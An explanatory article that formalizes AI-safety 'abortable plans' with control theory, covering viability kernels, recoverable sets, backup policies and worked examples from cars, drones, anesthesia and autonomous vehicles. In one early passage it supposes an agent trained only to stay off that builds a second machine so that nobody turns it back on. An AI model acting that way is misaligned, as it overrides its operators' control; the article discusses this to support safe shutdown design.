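# Formalizing abortable plans as reachability and invariance properties

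## What does it mean to say that a plan can be stopped safely at any step?

An abortable plan is one that people can call off at any step without leaving harm behind. Many ordinary activities lack this property. A surgical team cannot walk away from an open patient, and a pilot who loses an engine late in the takeoff run is often safer taking off than braking on the remaining runway. Exact tools for such cases come from control theory, which studies how to steer systems that change over time, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program or machine behaves as its designers specified. The term "abortable plan" comes from AI safety, where the worry is that a capable system will already have set something in motion by the time its operators change their minds.

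Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* (2016), an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, defines an abortable plan as one that an operator can easily switch to having very little net impact on the world. In the entry's example, an AI tasked with painting a car pink begins by building tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. If the operators press a working shutdown button, the AI switches off or suspends itself to disk and takes no further action, but the machines it has already built may carry on. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines from the start so that, at any moment, one instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves.

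A plan can be stopped safely at a given step if the part the AI has already carried out and the abort subplan together have low impact, even if either would be harmful alone. The AI has to prepare the abort before anyone wants to use it, because nobody can fit a self-destruct mechanism to machines that are already loose. Abortability is therefore a property of the plan and each of its steps, and adding a stop button afterwards cannot provide it.

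*Shutdown utility function*, a neighboring entry, treats aborting as more desirable than plain shutdown but harder to build, and recommends working on plain shutdown first. Even plain shutdown can go wrong, because an agent whose only goal is to stay off might build a second machine to make sure nobody ever turns it back on.

### Stopping, pausing, aborting, undoing and finishing early

Stopping an agent means making it take no further action, even if the effects of its earlier actions continue. Aborting a plan means calling it off and bringing its effects to a safe end, which may require further action. In everyday speech, people use "stop" for both, which is harmless for a vacuum cleaner because its effects end when the motor stops.

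Builders of industrial machinery already have to distinguish between kinds of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists those in a European machine-safety standard. In category 0, the machine loses power at once. In category 1, the motors keep their power until the machine has come to rest, and then the power goes off. Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. A category 1 stop is a small abort, since the motors have to work to bring the moving parts to rest.

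A pause stops a plan in a way that lets it resume later. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a control layer for AI agents that operate ordinary software through its screens and buttons. The layer has separate controls for pausing an agent, patching its task and rolling it back. A pause freezes the agent at the boundary of the current step. After a patch, the control layer blocks any leftover actions from the old version of the task. It does nothing about actions the agent has already sent.

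Undoing a plan requires more than aborting it, because undoing restores an earlier state. Aborting a paint job may leave a car partly repainted, while undoing it returns the car to its old color. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) classify AI agents' actions by how far they can be reversed. Deleting a file that the agent has just created reverses the creation exactly. An email can't be unsent, but the agent can send a correction, which they count as compensation. A settled payment, or the deletion of the only copy of some data, has neither an inverse nor an acceptable compensation. They also distinguish the agent's own record of the task, which an operator can always roll back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which can be only partly rolled back. An agent's memory can therefore be reset to step three while effects of step seven remain in the world.

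Finally, the AI can finish early by delivering a smaller version of the goal. It completes the door it has begun, removes the machines and leaves the rest of the car alone, much as a surgeon who gives up an operation still closes the wound. Sometimes this takes less work than any other way to abort.

People now ask for several of these at once. In May 2026 a scientific exchange in Singapore brought together AI developers, government institutes, academics and civil society groups, and the resulting consensus came with ten principles for managing AI agents. The one on interruptibility calls for human operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary, as well as for halting it.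 Taken literally, this is more than anyone can deliver, because some actions may be irreversible, as the principle itself acknowledges. For those, an operator can at best arrange a safe end.

European law has a similar mixture. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state.

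There is little research on the technical means. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found some mechanism for rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

### States, actions and disturbances

The formal readings of "abortable" share one simple model of the world. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, set it out for a robot and its surroundings. The state is a collection of variables that suffices to describe the whole system and predict how it will behave. At each step the agent chooses an action. A disturbance is anything else that affects the next state: weather, worn parts, other people's actions, errors in the model itself. A transition rule combines them:

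next state = *f*(state, action, disturbance).

Whether a plan counts as safe to stop depends on what the state includes. For the pink car, it has to include the number of machines, where they are and whether they still respond to the self-destruct signal. If the state recorded only whether the AI was on or off, every shutdown would count as a successful abort. The model also moves in steps, so a proof about it covers only the moments when steps end. Hsu and colleagues warn that engineers must check separately that nothing goes wrong between those moments.

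Two sets of states define "safe". The first, the constraint set, contains the states that break no safety rule, so the robot is not touching a wall and the machines are not consuming the garage. It includes states in which the system cannot safely be left for long, such as when a drone is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away but has not yet hit it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same distinction between a robot that is collision-free now and one that some choice of controls can keep collision-free for all future time.

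The safe set is narrower, containing only the states to which an abort should lead and in which the system can then remain. For a robot among fixed obstacles, any state in which it stands still without touching anything will do. For the pink car, it might be any state with no live machines in it. The term "safe set" has different meanings in the literature. Hsu and colleagues use it for any set of failure-free states in which some way of acting can keep the system forever, and some other control papers use it for the constraint set.

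Most of the difficulty lies in the phrases "for some action" and "for every disturbance". For example, suppose a drone flies over a row of numbered squares, with a landing pad on squares 1, 2 and 3 and a tree on square 7. At each step, the drone's controller moves it up to two squares in either direction or leaves it in place. Then the wind shifts it one square left or right, or not at all. The constraint set is every square short of the tree, and the safe set is the pad. When an abort order arrives, the drone has two steps to get over the pad.

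If the drone starts over square 5, the controller moves it two squares toward the pad, to square 3, and the wind leaves it over square 2, 3 or 4. From each of these, the controller can aim its second move at square 2, the middle of the pad, where no gust can push the drone off the pad. It can keep the drone over the pad by aiming at square 2 at every later step. So some choice of actions makes the abort succeed for every disturbance.

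The same tactic can fail from square 6. If the wind is against the drone at both steps, it moves from 6 to 5 to 4 and ends one square short. In still air it would move from 6 to 4 to 2 and arrive. An abort from square 6 is therefore possible within two steps but not certain, although a third step would make it certain. If the three winds are equally likely at each step and independent of one another, the drone arrives in time in eight cases out of nine. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues consider a guarantee with a small probability of failure appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, but dangerous for high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars, where the rare event it discounts may be the one that matters.

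The order of "there is an action" and "for all disturbances" also matters. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the usual definition of a set that a system can stay in despite disturbances, which requires that for every state in the set there is an action such that, for all disturbances, the next state is in the set again. The action is chosen before the disturbance, so it has to work against every possible one. This condition becomes severe if the pad is only square 2. If the controller could see each gust before moving, it would cancel the gust, and from square 4 it would always be over the pad after two steps. But a controller that must move first can't be sure of ending over the pad from any square, because the last gust may carry the drone off.

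The controller also cannot commit to its moves in advance. With the three-square pad and a start over square 5, every fixed pair of moves fails for some wind, because two gusts can spread the outcome over five squares. The abort works only as a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far, which control theorists call a policy.

Planning researchers have names for these grades of assurance. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) calls a plan weak if it reaches the goal when the environment cooperates, and strong if it reaches the goal however the environment reacts. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes an intermediate grade, the strong cyclic plan, in which every partial execution can still be extended to one that reaches the goal. Its example is trying to pick up an object until an attempt succeeds. The drone with the one-square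 pad can follow such a plan because, although a gust may spoil any attempt, another attempt may work after every miss.

### What the informal sentence leaves open

The claim that a plan can be stopped safely at any step cannot be checked until someone specifies which states count as safe. The European rule requires a halt in a safe state but does not define "safe state". Yudkowsky's low net impact is a condition on the end state, but it still needs a measure of impact.

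The definition also needs a deadline for completing the abort. Suppose the painting machines double in number every hour and the self-destruct signal takes a day to reach them. By then each machine has become almost 17 million. The abort may still work, but the plan will have been out of control for a day, which is not clear from saying that it can be stopped "at any time".

The action that brings the system to safety may come from the agent, the operator, or a mechanism that keeps working after the agent stops. This matters because an AI that has just been switched off cannot broadcast anything.

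A guarantee also needs a list of the disturbances it covers. Derajić treats disturbances and obstacle movements as adversarial within fixed bounds, so a proof covers even the worst wind within those bounds, but not stronger wind. Whoever writes the specification must also choose whether to require an abort that is certain to succeed or one that only could. The drone over square 6 shows how much these requirements can differ when nothing else changes.

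Control theory and formal verification offer three main ways to settle these choices:

- **Invariance.** The plan stays inside a set of states in which some choice of actions can keep the system forever without breaking a safety rule, the property that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls control invariance.
- **Return by a deadline.** From every state that the plan may reach, some way of acting brings the system to the safe set within a fixed time, whatever the disturbances within the assumed bounds.
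- **Possibility.** In every state that the plan may reach, at least one continuation leads to a safe state, a condition that computer scientists write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system may develop.

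## When is a stoppable plan one that stays inside a control-invariant set?

On the invariance reading, a plan is safe to stop if harm stays avoidable at every step. With *x* for a state, *u* for an action, *w* for a disturbance and *f* for the transition rule, a set *S* is control-invariant if

for every *x* in *S* there is a *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *S* for every possible *w*.

The condition covers only one step, but it applies again after every step, so a controller can hold the system in *S* forever. If *S* lies inside the constraint set, the system never breaks a safety rule. A plan meets the standard if every state it may pass through, under any disturbance, belongs to such a set. Anyone who calls off the plan can then avoid harm indefinitely. The drone near the tree meets this standard on every square short of the tree. From square 6, the controller can move the drone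 two squares away, and the worst gust then leaves it over square 5.

The mathematics goes back to Nagumo, who proved in 1942 that if the motion at every point on the edge of a set leads inward or along the edge, no path that starts in the set can leave it. Blanchini and Miani (2008) explain the theorem with circles and squares in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied systems that move in steps, with a controller and with disturbances from a known range. Bertsekas proved that the starting states from which a controller can keep the system in a region forever make up the largest control-invariant set in that region.

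This largest set is called the "viability kernel", a name from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, define it for continuous-time systems as the set of states from which at least one trajectory never leaves the constraint set. Their systems have no disturbances, but adding Bertsekas's "for every possible *w*" extends the definition to disturbances such as wind and faults. Blanchini (1999), in *Set invariance in control*, surveys the uses of such sets in control engineering, with a bibliography of 178 works. According to Blanchini and Miani, engineers had abandoned the early methods because the computers of the time were too weak.

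### The car and the wall

A car drives straight at a wall at speed *v*, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to *a*. The only safety rule is that it must not hit the wall, and stopping with the bumper just touching does not count as a hit. Under full braking, the car takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*). The viability kernel therefore contains exactly the states in which the wall is at least *v*²/(2*a*) away.

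A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If it is 30 m from the wall, it has not yet violated any constraint, and a monitor that checks only for collisions would raise no alarm, but the car is already outside the kernel. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. To stop in time, the driver had to start braking at least 10 m further back, half a second earlier.

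The car's margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant until the car stops. The set of states with a margin of zero or more is therefore control-invariant. If the car instead continues at 20 m/s, it loses 20 m of margin every second. A plan to drive toward the wall and brake later is abortable until the margin reaches zero, and the driver can calculate in advance when that will happen.

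Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) state in *Safe Value Functions* that any system without disturbances fails within finite time once it has left its viability kernel, whatever the controller does. With disturbances, the controller can no longer guarantee safety once the drone is outside the kernel, but a favorable gust may still prevent failure.

Aubin and Frankowska work out a similar case from economics. Consumption of a scarce good grows exponentially unless a price holds it down. It must never exceed a ceiling, and the price can rise only at a limited speed. They calculate a "last warning" level of consumption, above which even the fastest price rise comes too late. If the growth rate, the ceiling and the price's top speed are all 1, and the price starts at zero, this level is about 0.63. If the price starts rising at top speed when consumption reaches that level, consumption stops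 growing exactly at the ceiling. If the price could rise twice as fast, the warning level would be about 0.79.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

School physics gives the kernel for the car. Most systems have no such formula, and a computer has to find the set by elimination. The procedure that Bertsekas analyzed starts with the whole constraint set and deletes every state from which no action keeps all possible successors in the set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the deleted ones, so the computer checks again, and it continues until a round deletes nothing. Each round replaces the current set *Z* with

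*R*(*Z*) = all *x* in *Z* for which some *u* puts *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) in *Z* for every possible *w*.

The procedure ends at a fixed point, which is a set with *R*(*Z*) = *Z*.

Suppose the car moves in whole squares, starts at most 10 squares from the wall and has a speed of 0 to 4 squares per step. At each step the driver changes the speed by at most one, and the car then moves forward by the new speed. For each speed, the table shows the shortest distance from the wall that is still in the set.

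| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A car at speed 4 and distance 5 survives the first two rounds because the driver can brake to speed 3 and arrive at distance 2, which breaks no rule. But from there, the best the driver can do is reach the wall at speed 2, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 2 therefore deletes speed 3 at distance 2, and round 3 deletes speed 4 at distance 5. Round 4 deletes nothing, so 45 of the 55 states remain. After *n* rounds, the set contains the states from which the driver can avoid a crash for at least *n* steps.

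The procedure never deletes a state of the kernel, because each such state has an action that leads back into the kernel. The set that remains at the end is control-invariant, since every state in it passed the final check. The kernel is the largest such set, so the remaining set is the kernel. If there are finitely many states, the procedure ends, because every round except the last deletes at least one.

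With infinitely many states, the procedure may go on forever, and even its limit can be wrong. Suppose a robot that can't stand still is in a room with infinitely many corridors. The first corridor is one step long, the second two steps, and so on, and each ends in a pit. For any number of steps, the robot can choose a corridor long enough to survive that many, so no round deletes the room, even though the robot must eventually fall into a pit. Bertsekas gives numerical examples with the same defect and shows that compactness rules it out. If the next state is a continuous function of the state and the action, plus a disturbance from a fixed range, and if the constraint set and the set of permitted actions are closed and bounded, then the successive sets converge to the true kernel.

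Even then, stopping the computation after a finite number of rounds may leave a set that is too large, containing states from which the controller can only postpone the crash. For a safety guarantee, any error must make the computed set too small instead.

The number of variables is usually the bigger obstacle. On a grid with 100 values for each variable, a car described by its distance and speed has 10,000 cells. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six variables and a trillion cells. Adding the drone's tilt and how fast it is turning makes twelve variables and 10²⁴ cells. In each round the computer may have to check every cell with every action and every disturbance. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) that for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, no algorithm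 can solve the problem exactly in every case.

One way around this is to accept a smaller control-invariant set with a simple shape. For linear systems, Bertsekas showed how to compute ellipsoids within which a simple controller can hold the state, provided that the system can be stabilized and the controller has enough force. An ellipsoid centered at the origin in twelve variables takes only 78 numbers to describe. But many states outside it may also be safe, so a plan that has to stay inside gives up options unnecessarily. Blanchini and Miani present this as a choice between a conservative set and an intractable one.

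### Repairing learned controllers before the point of no return

Kresse and colleagues apply the same backward reasoning to controllers that have learned by trial and error. Blocking every action that leads directly to an unsafe state does not make such a controller safe, because the mistake may have happened many steps earlier. Their program, ReachECO, computes an overestimate of the states the controller may reach at each step, so that it misses none. If these states would lead to a violation, it searches for a different action. If no action helps, it goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It continues until it finds a remedy or reaches the start, and it can record the states from which it has shown that a violation is unavoidable.

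The researchers tested ReachECO on simulated cruise control, where a car must not run into a slower one ahead and the exact braking boundary can be calculated from physics. In one experiment, ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, and the only remedy it tried was full braking. It repaired all five controllers, in about 19 seconds on average, and proved them safe for all future time. Most of its changes were close to the braking boundary, which it had not been given. When the researchers supplied the boundary, the average fell to about 2 seconds. In an earlier test with a smaller range of starting distances, keeping a record of lost states cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

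In another test, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles. It had no accidents in 1,000 trial runs, but the program could prove the car safe only after changing the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space. The trial runs had almost never visited some of these regions. Either the trials missed rare accidents or the program's overestimate was too large, and Kresse and colleagues do not settle which. All their test systems have few variables, and they consider handling larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

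### Circling forever

Invariance requires that harm stay avoidable, and a plan can satisfy it without ever ending. An aircraft in a holding pattern, for example, breaks no safety rule. If the model includes only position and speed, the aircraft can circle forever, so every state of the flight is in the kernel. Similarly, the drone can hover near square 4 forever, and the landing pad isn't part of the calculation.

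The result changes when the state includes fuel. Suppose the aircraft burns one unit of fuel a minute and crashes if it runs out in the air. At 20 minutes from the runway, a state with 15 units left is outside the kernel, although the aircraft is still flying normally. A state with 50 units is inside, and the crew can circle at that distance for half an hour before they have to head for the runway. Because fuel is finite, the aircraft must eventually land to stay safe, so the kernel contains only states from which it can still land.

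Here invariance forces the crew to land eventually because their fuel is limited. With a larger tank, they could put off landing for hours, and with refueling in the air, they could again circle forever. Ruling out such delays requires a landing deadline.

### What the choice of constraints decides

The choice of constraints determines where the point of no return lies. If the car may not brake harder than 2 m/s², for the sake of its passengers, the point of no return at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 100 m from the wall. If another rule forbids driving slower than 10 m/s, the kernel is empty, because the car can't stop and will eventually hit the wall from any state.

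Omitting a constraint can do more damage than making one too strict. Suppose the rules for the machines painting the car pink require only that they stay on the car and number fewer than a thousand. Machines that no longer respond to the self-destruct signal can satisfy these rules indefinitely if they stay where they are and have stopped copying themselves. States with such machines can therefore lie in the kernel, even though the operators can no longer remove the machines. Adding a rule that every machine must respond to the signal would exclude these states, as well as earlier states from which nobody can prevent the loss of response.

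### From a possible action to a controller

A suitable action exists for every state in the kernel, but the controller may not take it. A car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in the kernel even if the driver is asleep. Massiani and colleagues therefore define a safe controller separately, as one that avoids failure from every state in the kernel.

A computed kernel at least narrows the choice of action. Blanchini and Miani describe a procedure in which engineers compute and store the sets in advance, and during operation the controller picks an action that keeps the next state in the stored set. One of their examples is a warehouse. Suppose its stock must stay between 0 and 4 units, customers take 1 to 3 units a day, and the factory can make up to 4. If one unit is in stock in the morning, the factory must make at least two more in case customers want three. It may make as many as four, since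 customers will take at least one.

That still leaves several permitted actions. Bertsekas notes that the method yields a collection of control laws, and an engineer can sometimes choose one with other useful features. Aubin and Frankowska favor a form of inertia, which keeps the control unchanged for as long as it works and then changes it as slowly as possible. An engineer can also fix a backup policy in advance.

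Massiani and colleagues let the controller learn the choice by penalizing failure. They prove that once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable. Designers often can't calculate that threshold, and a very large penalty can make learning harder. The proof also assumes an exactly optimal controller, which real training only approximates.

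### Keeping blood pressure within limits under anesthesia

Propofol, a common anesthetic, makes patients unconscious and also lowers their blood pressure. Because the drug already in the body keeps acting after the pump is switched off, a safety system has to intervene before the blood pressure reaches its limit. Fully automatic anesthesia has been slow to reach the clinic. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019), a review, found that most of the controllers performed adequately from an engineering standpoint, but that none was yet completely acceptable for clinical use without a human in the loop.

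*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) presents a safety system based on viability kernels, simulated with models of nine at-risk patients. An ordinary controller adjusts the infusion to reach the desired depth of anesthesia. The safety system does not intervene while the patient's state is well inside the kernel. When the state reaches the edge, the safety system takes over and chooses an infusion rate that keeps the state inside.

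Yousefi and colleagues first assumed that the system had an exact model of each patient. Under that assumption, it could bring all nine patients to adequate anesthesia when blood pressure was allowed to fall by up to 50%, but not when the limit was 30% or 40%.

Nobody knows beforehand which model fits a patient. Yousefi and colleagues therefore tried using only the states that lie in every model's kernel. This kept every patient's blood pressure within the 50% limit, but it was so restrictive that most patients did not reach adequate anesthesia.

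Yousefi and colleagues then had the system discard any model whose prediction differed from the patient's measured blood pressure by more than 17%, and recompute the shared kernel from the rest. The first few minutes of data ruled out the outliers, and all nine patients reached the target depth. The guarantee depends on one of the models being right for the patient, which they admit may not be realistic.

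## What does a deadline for returning to safety add?

Invariance alone allows an aircraft to circle an airport for as long as its fuel lasts, but an operator who calls off the flight wants the aircraft on the ground by a certain time. With a deadline, a plan is safe to stop if, from every state it may pass through, some way of acting brings the system to the safe set within a time *T* without breaking a safety rule on the way. *T* is measured from the moment somebody calls the plan off, so an aircraft with a 30-minute deadline may circle all afternoon before then, provided that it can always land within 30 minutes.

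Engineers usually choose a backup policy in advance, which is a rule such as "brake as hard as possible" or "fly home and hover over the pad". Its recoverable set for the horizon *T* contains the states from which the policy brings the system to the safe set within *T* without letting it leave the constraint set, whatever the disturbances.

Without disturbances, a computer can test whether a state is recoverable by simulating the backup policy from that state for *T* seconds. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) ran such a simulation for a drone model with 16 variables in about 5 milliseconds. According to the paper, grid-based methods are limited to four or five variables.

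With disturbances, simulating one path is not enough, so Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, simulate a system with twice as many variables. Its state gives two opposite corners of a box that contains every state the disturbances could produce. If the whole box ends up inside the safe set, the real system does too. The box may be larger than necessary, in which case the computer rejects some recoverable states.

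### Working backward from the safe set

A fixed policy may fail from states where a better controller would succeed. To find every state from which some policy meets the deadline, a computer can start with the safe set *S* and work backward:

*K*₀ = *S*

*K*ₙ₊₁ = all *x* in the constraint set for which some *u* puts *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) in *K*ₙ for every possible *w*.

*Learning Model Predictive Control for iterative tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (2016) calls *K*ₙ an *n*-step controllable set, or a stabilizable set if *S* is control-invariant.

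For the drone with its pad on squares 1 to 3 and a tree on square 7, *K*₁ is squares 1 to 4, *K*₂ is squares 1 to 5 and *K*₃ is squares 1 to 6, so after three rounds the set contains every square short of the tree. From square 6, the controller moves the drone to square 4, and the wind leaves it over square 3, 4 or 5, all of which are in *K*₂. But if the backup policy moves the drone only one square at a time, a steady headwind cancels every move, so that policy's recoverable set is just the pad, however long the deadline.

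This recursion starts with too few states, unlike the deletion procedure for the viability kernel. If *S* is control-invariant, each *K*ₙ contains the one before it, and every state in *K*ₙ₊₁ has an action that leads into *K*ₙ. Every *K*ₙ is therefore control-invariant, so stopping the computation after any round still gives a valid guarantee.

### Why a recoverable set is control-invariant

The same holds for a fixed backup policy, on one condition. If the policy keeps the system in the safe set once it is there, then the recoverable set is control-invariant for every horizon. Chen and colleagues credit the theorem to earlier work by Gurriet and colleagues. To prove it, take any state in the recoverable set and follow the backup policy for one step. There are two cases:

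1. **The state is already in the safe set.** The policy keeps the system there. Every state in the safe set is recoverable, since it has already arrived, so the next state is recoverable too.
2. **The state is outside the safe set.** The policy reaches the safe set within *T* steps, without leaving the constraint set. After one step, the system is further along the same path and needs at most *T* − 1 steps more, so the next state is again recoverable.

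The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set. The argument also holds under disturbances, because the guarantee for a recoverable state covers every sequence of disturbances, including those that begin with the gust that just occurred. Abate and Coogan state the result in this form.

The theorem lets engineers start with a small control-invariant set. According to *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), finding one is typically much easier than verifying that the system can stay in the whole constraint set. For example, a drone hovering over its pad is easy to analyze, and the backup policy extends the safety guarantee to every state from which it can bring the drone back there in time.

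The condition about staying in the safe set is essential. Suppose a raft drifts down a river one square per step, and its riders can't slow it. There is a jetty on square 3 and a waterfall on square 6. If the jetty is the safe set and the horizon is two steps, the recoverable set is squares 1, 2 and 3, because the raft reaches the jetty in time from each of them. But the raft then drifts to square 4, which is outside the recoverable set, and goes over the waterfall two steps later. The proof breaks down in the first case, because the raft can reach the safe set but can't stay there. If the riders have a rope and the backup policy is to tie up at the jetty, the same three squares are control-invariant.

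Some systems cannot stay in a safe place but can keep returning to it. If the river were a closed loop of six squares without a waterfall, the raft would pass the jetty every six steps. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) calls a set "within-*N*-step control invariant" if, from every state in the set, some sequence of actions leads back into it within *N* steps. The jetty on the loop has this property for *N* = 6. That may be enough for riders who can jump off as they pass, but it does not give them a place to wait.

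### The car with three seconds to stop

The car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² shows what the deadline adds to invariance. Let the safe set be the states in which the car is stationary and has not hit the wall, and let the backup policy be full braking. At 20 m/s and a kilometer from the wall, the car is well inside the viability kernel.

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. If the deadline is three seconds, the car may go no faster than 3 × 5 = 15 m/s, even on an empty road, whereas invariance alone imposes no speed limit there. The recoverable set consists of the states in which the speed is at most 15 m/s and the wall is at least the braking distance away, which is 22.5 m at 15 m/s.

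The limit also depends on the backup policy and on when the clock starts. If the policy brakes at only 2 m/s² to spare the passengers, the top speed falls to 6 m/s. If it brakes fully but the command takes a second to reach the brakes, only two seconds of braking remain and the top speed is 10 m/s.

### Choosing the deadline

A longer deadline never shrinks the recoverable set, as long as the backup policy keeps the system in the safe set once it gets there. Chen and colleagues show that deadlines add. For example, if a policy can reach the two-second recoverable set within three seconds, it can reach the safe set within five.

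For a car with a top speed of 50 m/s, extending the deadline beyond ten seconds adds no recoverable states, because full braking can stop the car from any speed within that time. With a ten-second deadline, the recoverable set is the whole viability kernel. In other systems, the recoverable set is smaller than the viability kernel even with an unlimited deadline. If the safe set for the pink car allows no live machines, states with machines that do not respond to the self-destruct signal are not recoverable for any *T*, although some of them lie in the viability kernel.

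A longer deadline enlarges the set of states from which the plan can be aborted, but it weakens the guarantee, since the plan may run on for longer after somebody calls it off. Long returns are also harder to verify when other people are involved. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) points out that the area other road users might occupy grows with the length of the forecast, until hardly any route is provably free. A short deadline may require a stricter safety controller or be impossible for the vehicle to meet, as Nigam and Talcott (2023) explain in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*. It makes sense to begin with the longest delay the operators could tolerate, and to change the plan or the backup policy if the plan does not fit inside the resulting set.

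A better backup policy can enlarge the recoverable set without extending the deadline. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. Their first backup policy steered back to the middle of the lane at a set speed. Its recoverable set was clearly smaller than the largest control-invariant set, which they approximated on a grid. When they changed the policy to slow to a stop and steer more aggressively, the two sets became almost identical.

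### Enlarging the safe set with polynomials

Engineers can also enlarge the backup policy's target set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) does this with polynomials that are sums of squares, such as *x*² + (*x* − *y*)². Such a polynomial is never negative, so writing a safety margin in this form proves that the margin holds for infinitely many states without checking a grid of states.

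Their program searches for a control rule together with a polynomial in time and state. The states where the polynomial is below a threshold form a region that changes over time. The program looks for the largest starting region that meets these conditions:

- The starting region contains the original safe set and breaks no safety rule.
- Under the new control rule, which must respect the limits of the motors, the system stays in the changing region.
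- The region never extends beyond where it started.
- After a fixed time, the whole region lies inside the original safe set.

The starting region is then control-invariant, by much the same two-case argument as before. The controller uses the new rule outside the original safe set and the old backup policy inside it. Without the third condition, the system could leave the starting region on its way back to the safe set, and the region would then not be invariant even if the system met the deadline.

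Chun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems without disturbances: an object that must not cross a line and a drone model with four variables. In both, the final recoverable set was noticeably larger than with the original safe set, and the ordinary controller could act longer before the safety system had to intervene.

Part of the gain may come from extra time. In the test with the line, the system has two seconds to reach the enlarged set and up to two more to reach the original safe set, so a full return can take up to four seconds. The comparison gave the old policy only two. The search may also find a region that is not the largest possible, and Chun and colleagues leave systems with more variables to future work.

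### Harm on the way

A deadline limits how long an abort takes, but not how much harm occurs in that time. Suppose calling off an oil transfer takes ten minutes, during which a damaged hose leaks 100 liters a minute. The abort meets a ten-minute deadline, but 1,000 liters spill. Unless the constraint set limits spills, the state where the abort begins still counts as recoverable. A shorter deadline would help only indirectly, since a hose that leaks ten times as fast spills the same amount in one minute.

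The remedy is to add the total amount spilled to the state and cap it in the constraint set. With a cap of 500 liters, the transfer is no longer recoverable once closing the hose would take more than five minutes.

The abort can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard to reach a safe stop may be hit from behind. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, requires an emergency trajectory to stay safe throughout the transition as well as at its end, and warns that the maneuver itself might cause a collision when other road users do not follow the rules.

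### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

Cars in traffic need a recoverable set that changes with time, because a gap that is safe now may close in a second. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, start with a car stopped behind another stopped vehicle, in a place where stopping is allowed, and work backward in short time steps. A state is "invariably safe" if a collision-free path leads from it to another invariably safe state.

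Computing the full set would take too long on the road, so the method uses a smaller set of states in which the car either is far enough from the vehicle ahead to brake or can still swerve into the next lane and keep a safe distance there. This leaves out some maneuvers that combine braking and steering. In a simulated city scene with four other vehicles, the computation took less than 0.3 milliseconds, and the boundary of the smaller set was at most 3.1 m from the boundary of a set known to be too large.

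In the same scene, the car had two possible plans for overtaking, each covering 3.5 seconds. Neither led to a collision in that time. The plan that ended at 10.3 m/s left enough room to stop behind the next vehicle, but the one that ended slightly further along the road at 11.1 m/s did not.

Pek's thesis uses these sets in a safety system for a moving car. Before the car begins the next part of its intended route, the computer must find a fail-safe trajectory that branches off at the end of that part and finishes in an invariably safe state. If it finds none in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle. The thesis proves by induction over planning cycles that the car always has a safe way out. Following another vehicle at a safe distance also counts as invariably safe, so an operator who wants the car parked would need a narrower safe set.

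In August 2018, Pek tested the system in 127 runs with a BMW 7 Series on a fenced track. Foam dummies stood in for parked cars and pedestrians, and moving vehicles were simulated. For some runs, Pek wrote a deliberately bad planner that ignored obstacles and chose random speeds and swerves. In one of them, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s toward a foam car. After seven seconds the fail-safe trajectory took over, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. Pek reports that the system kept the car safe throughout the tests.

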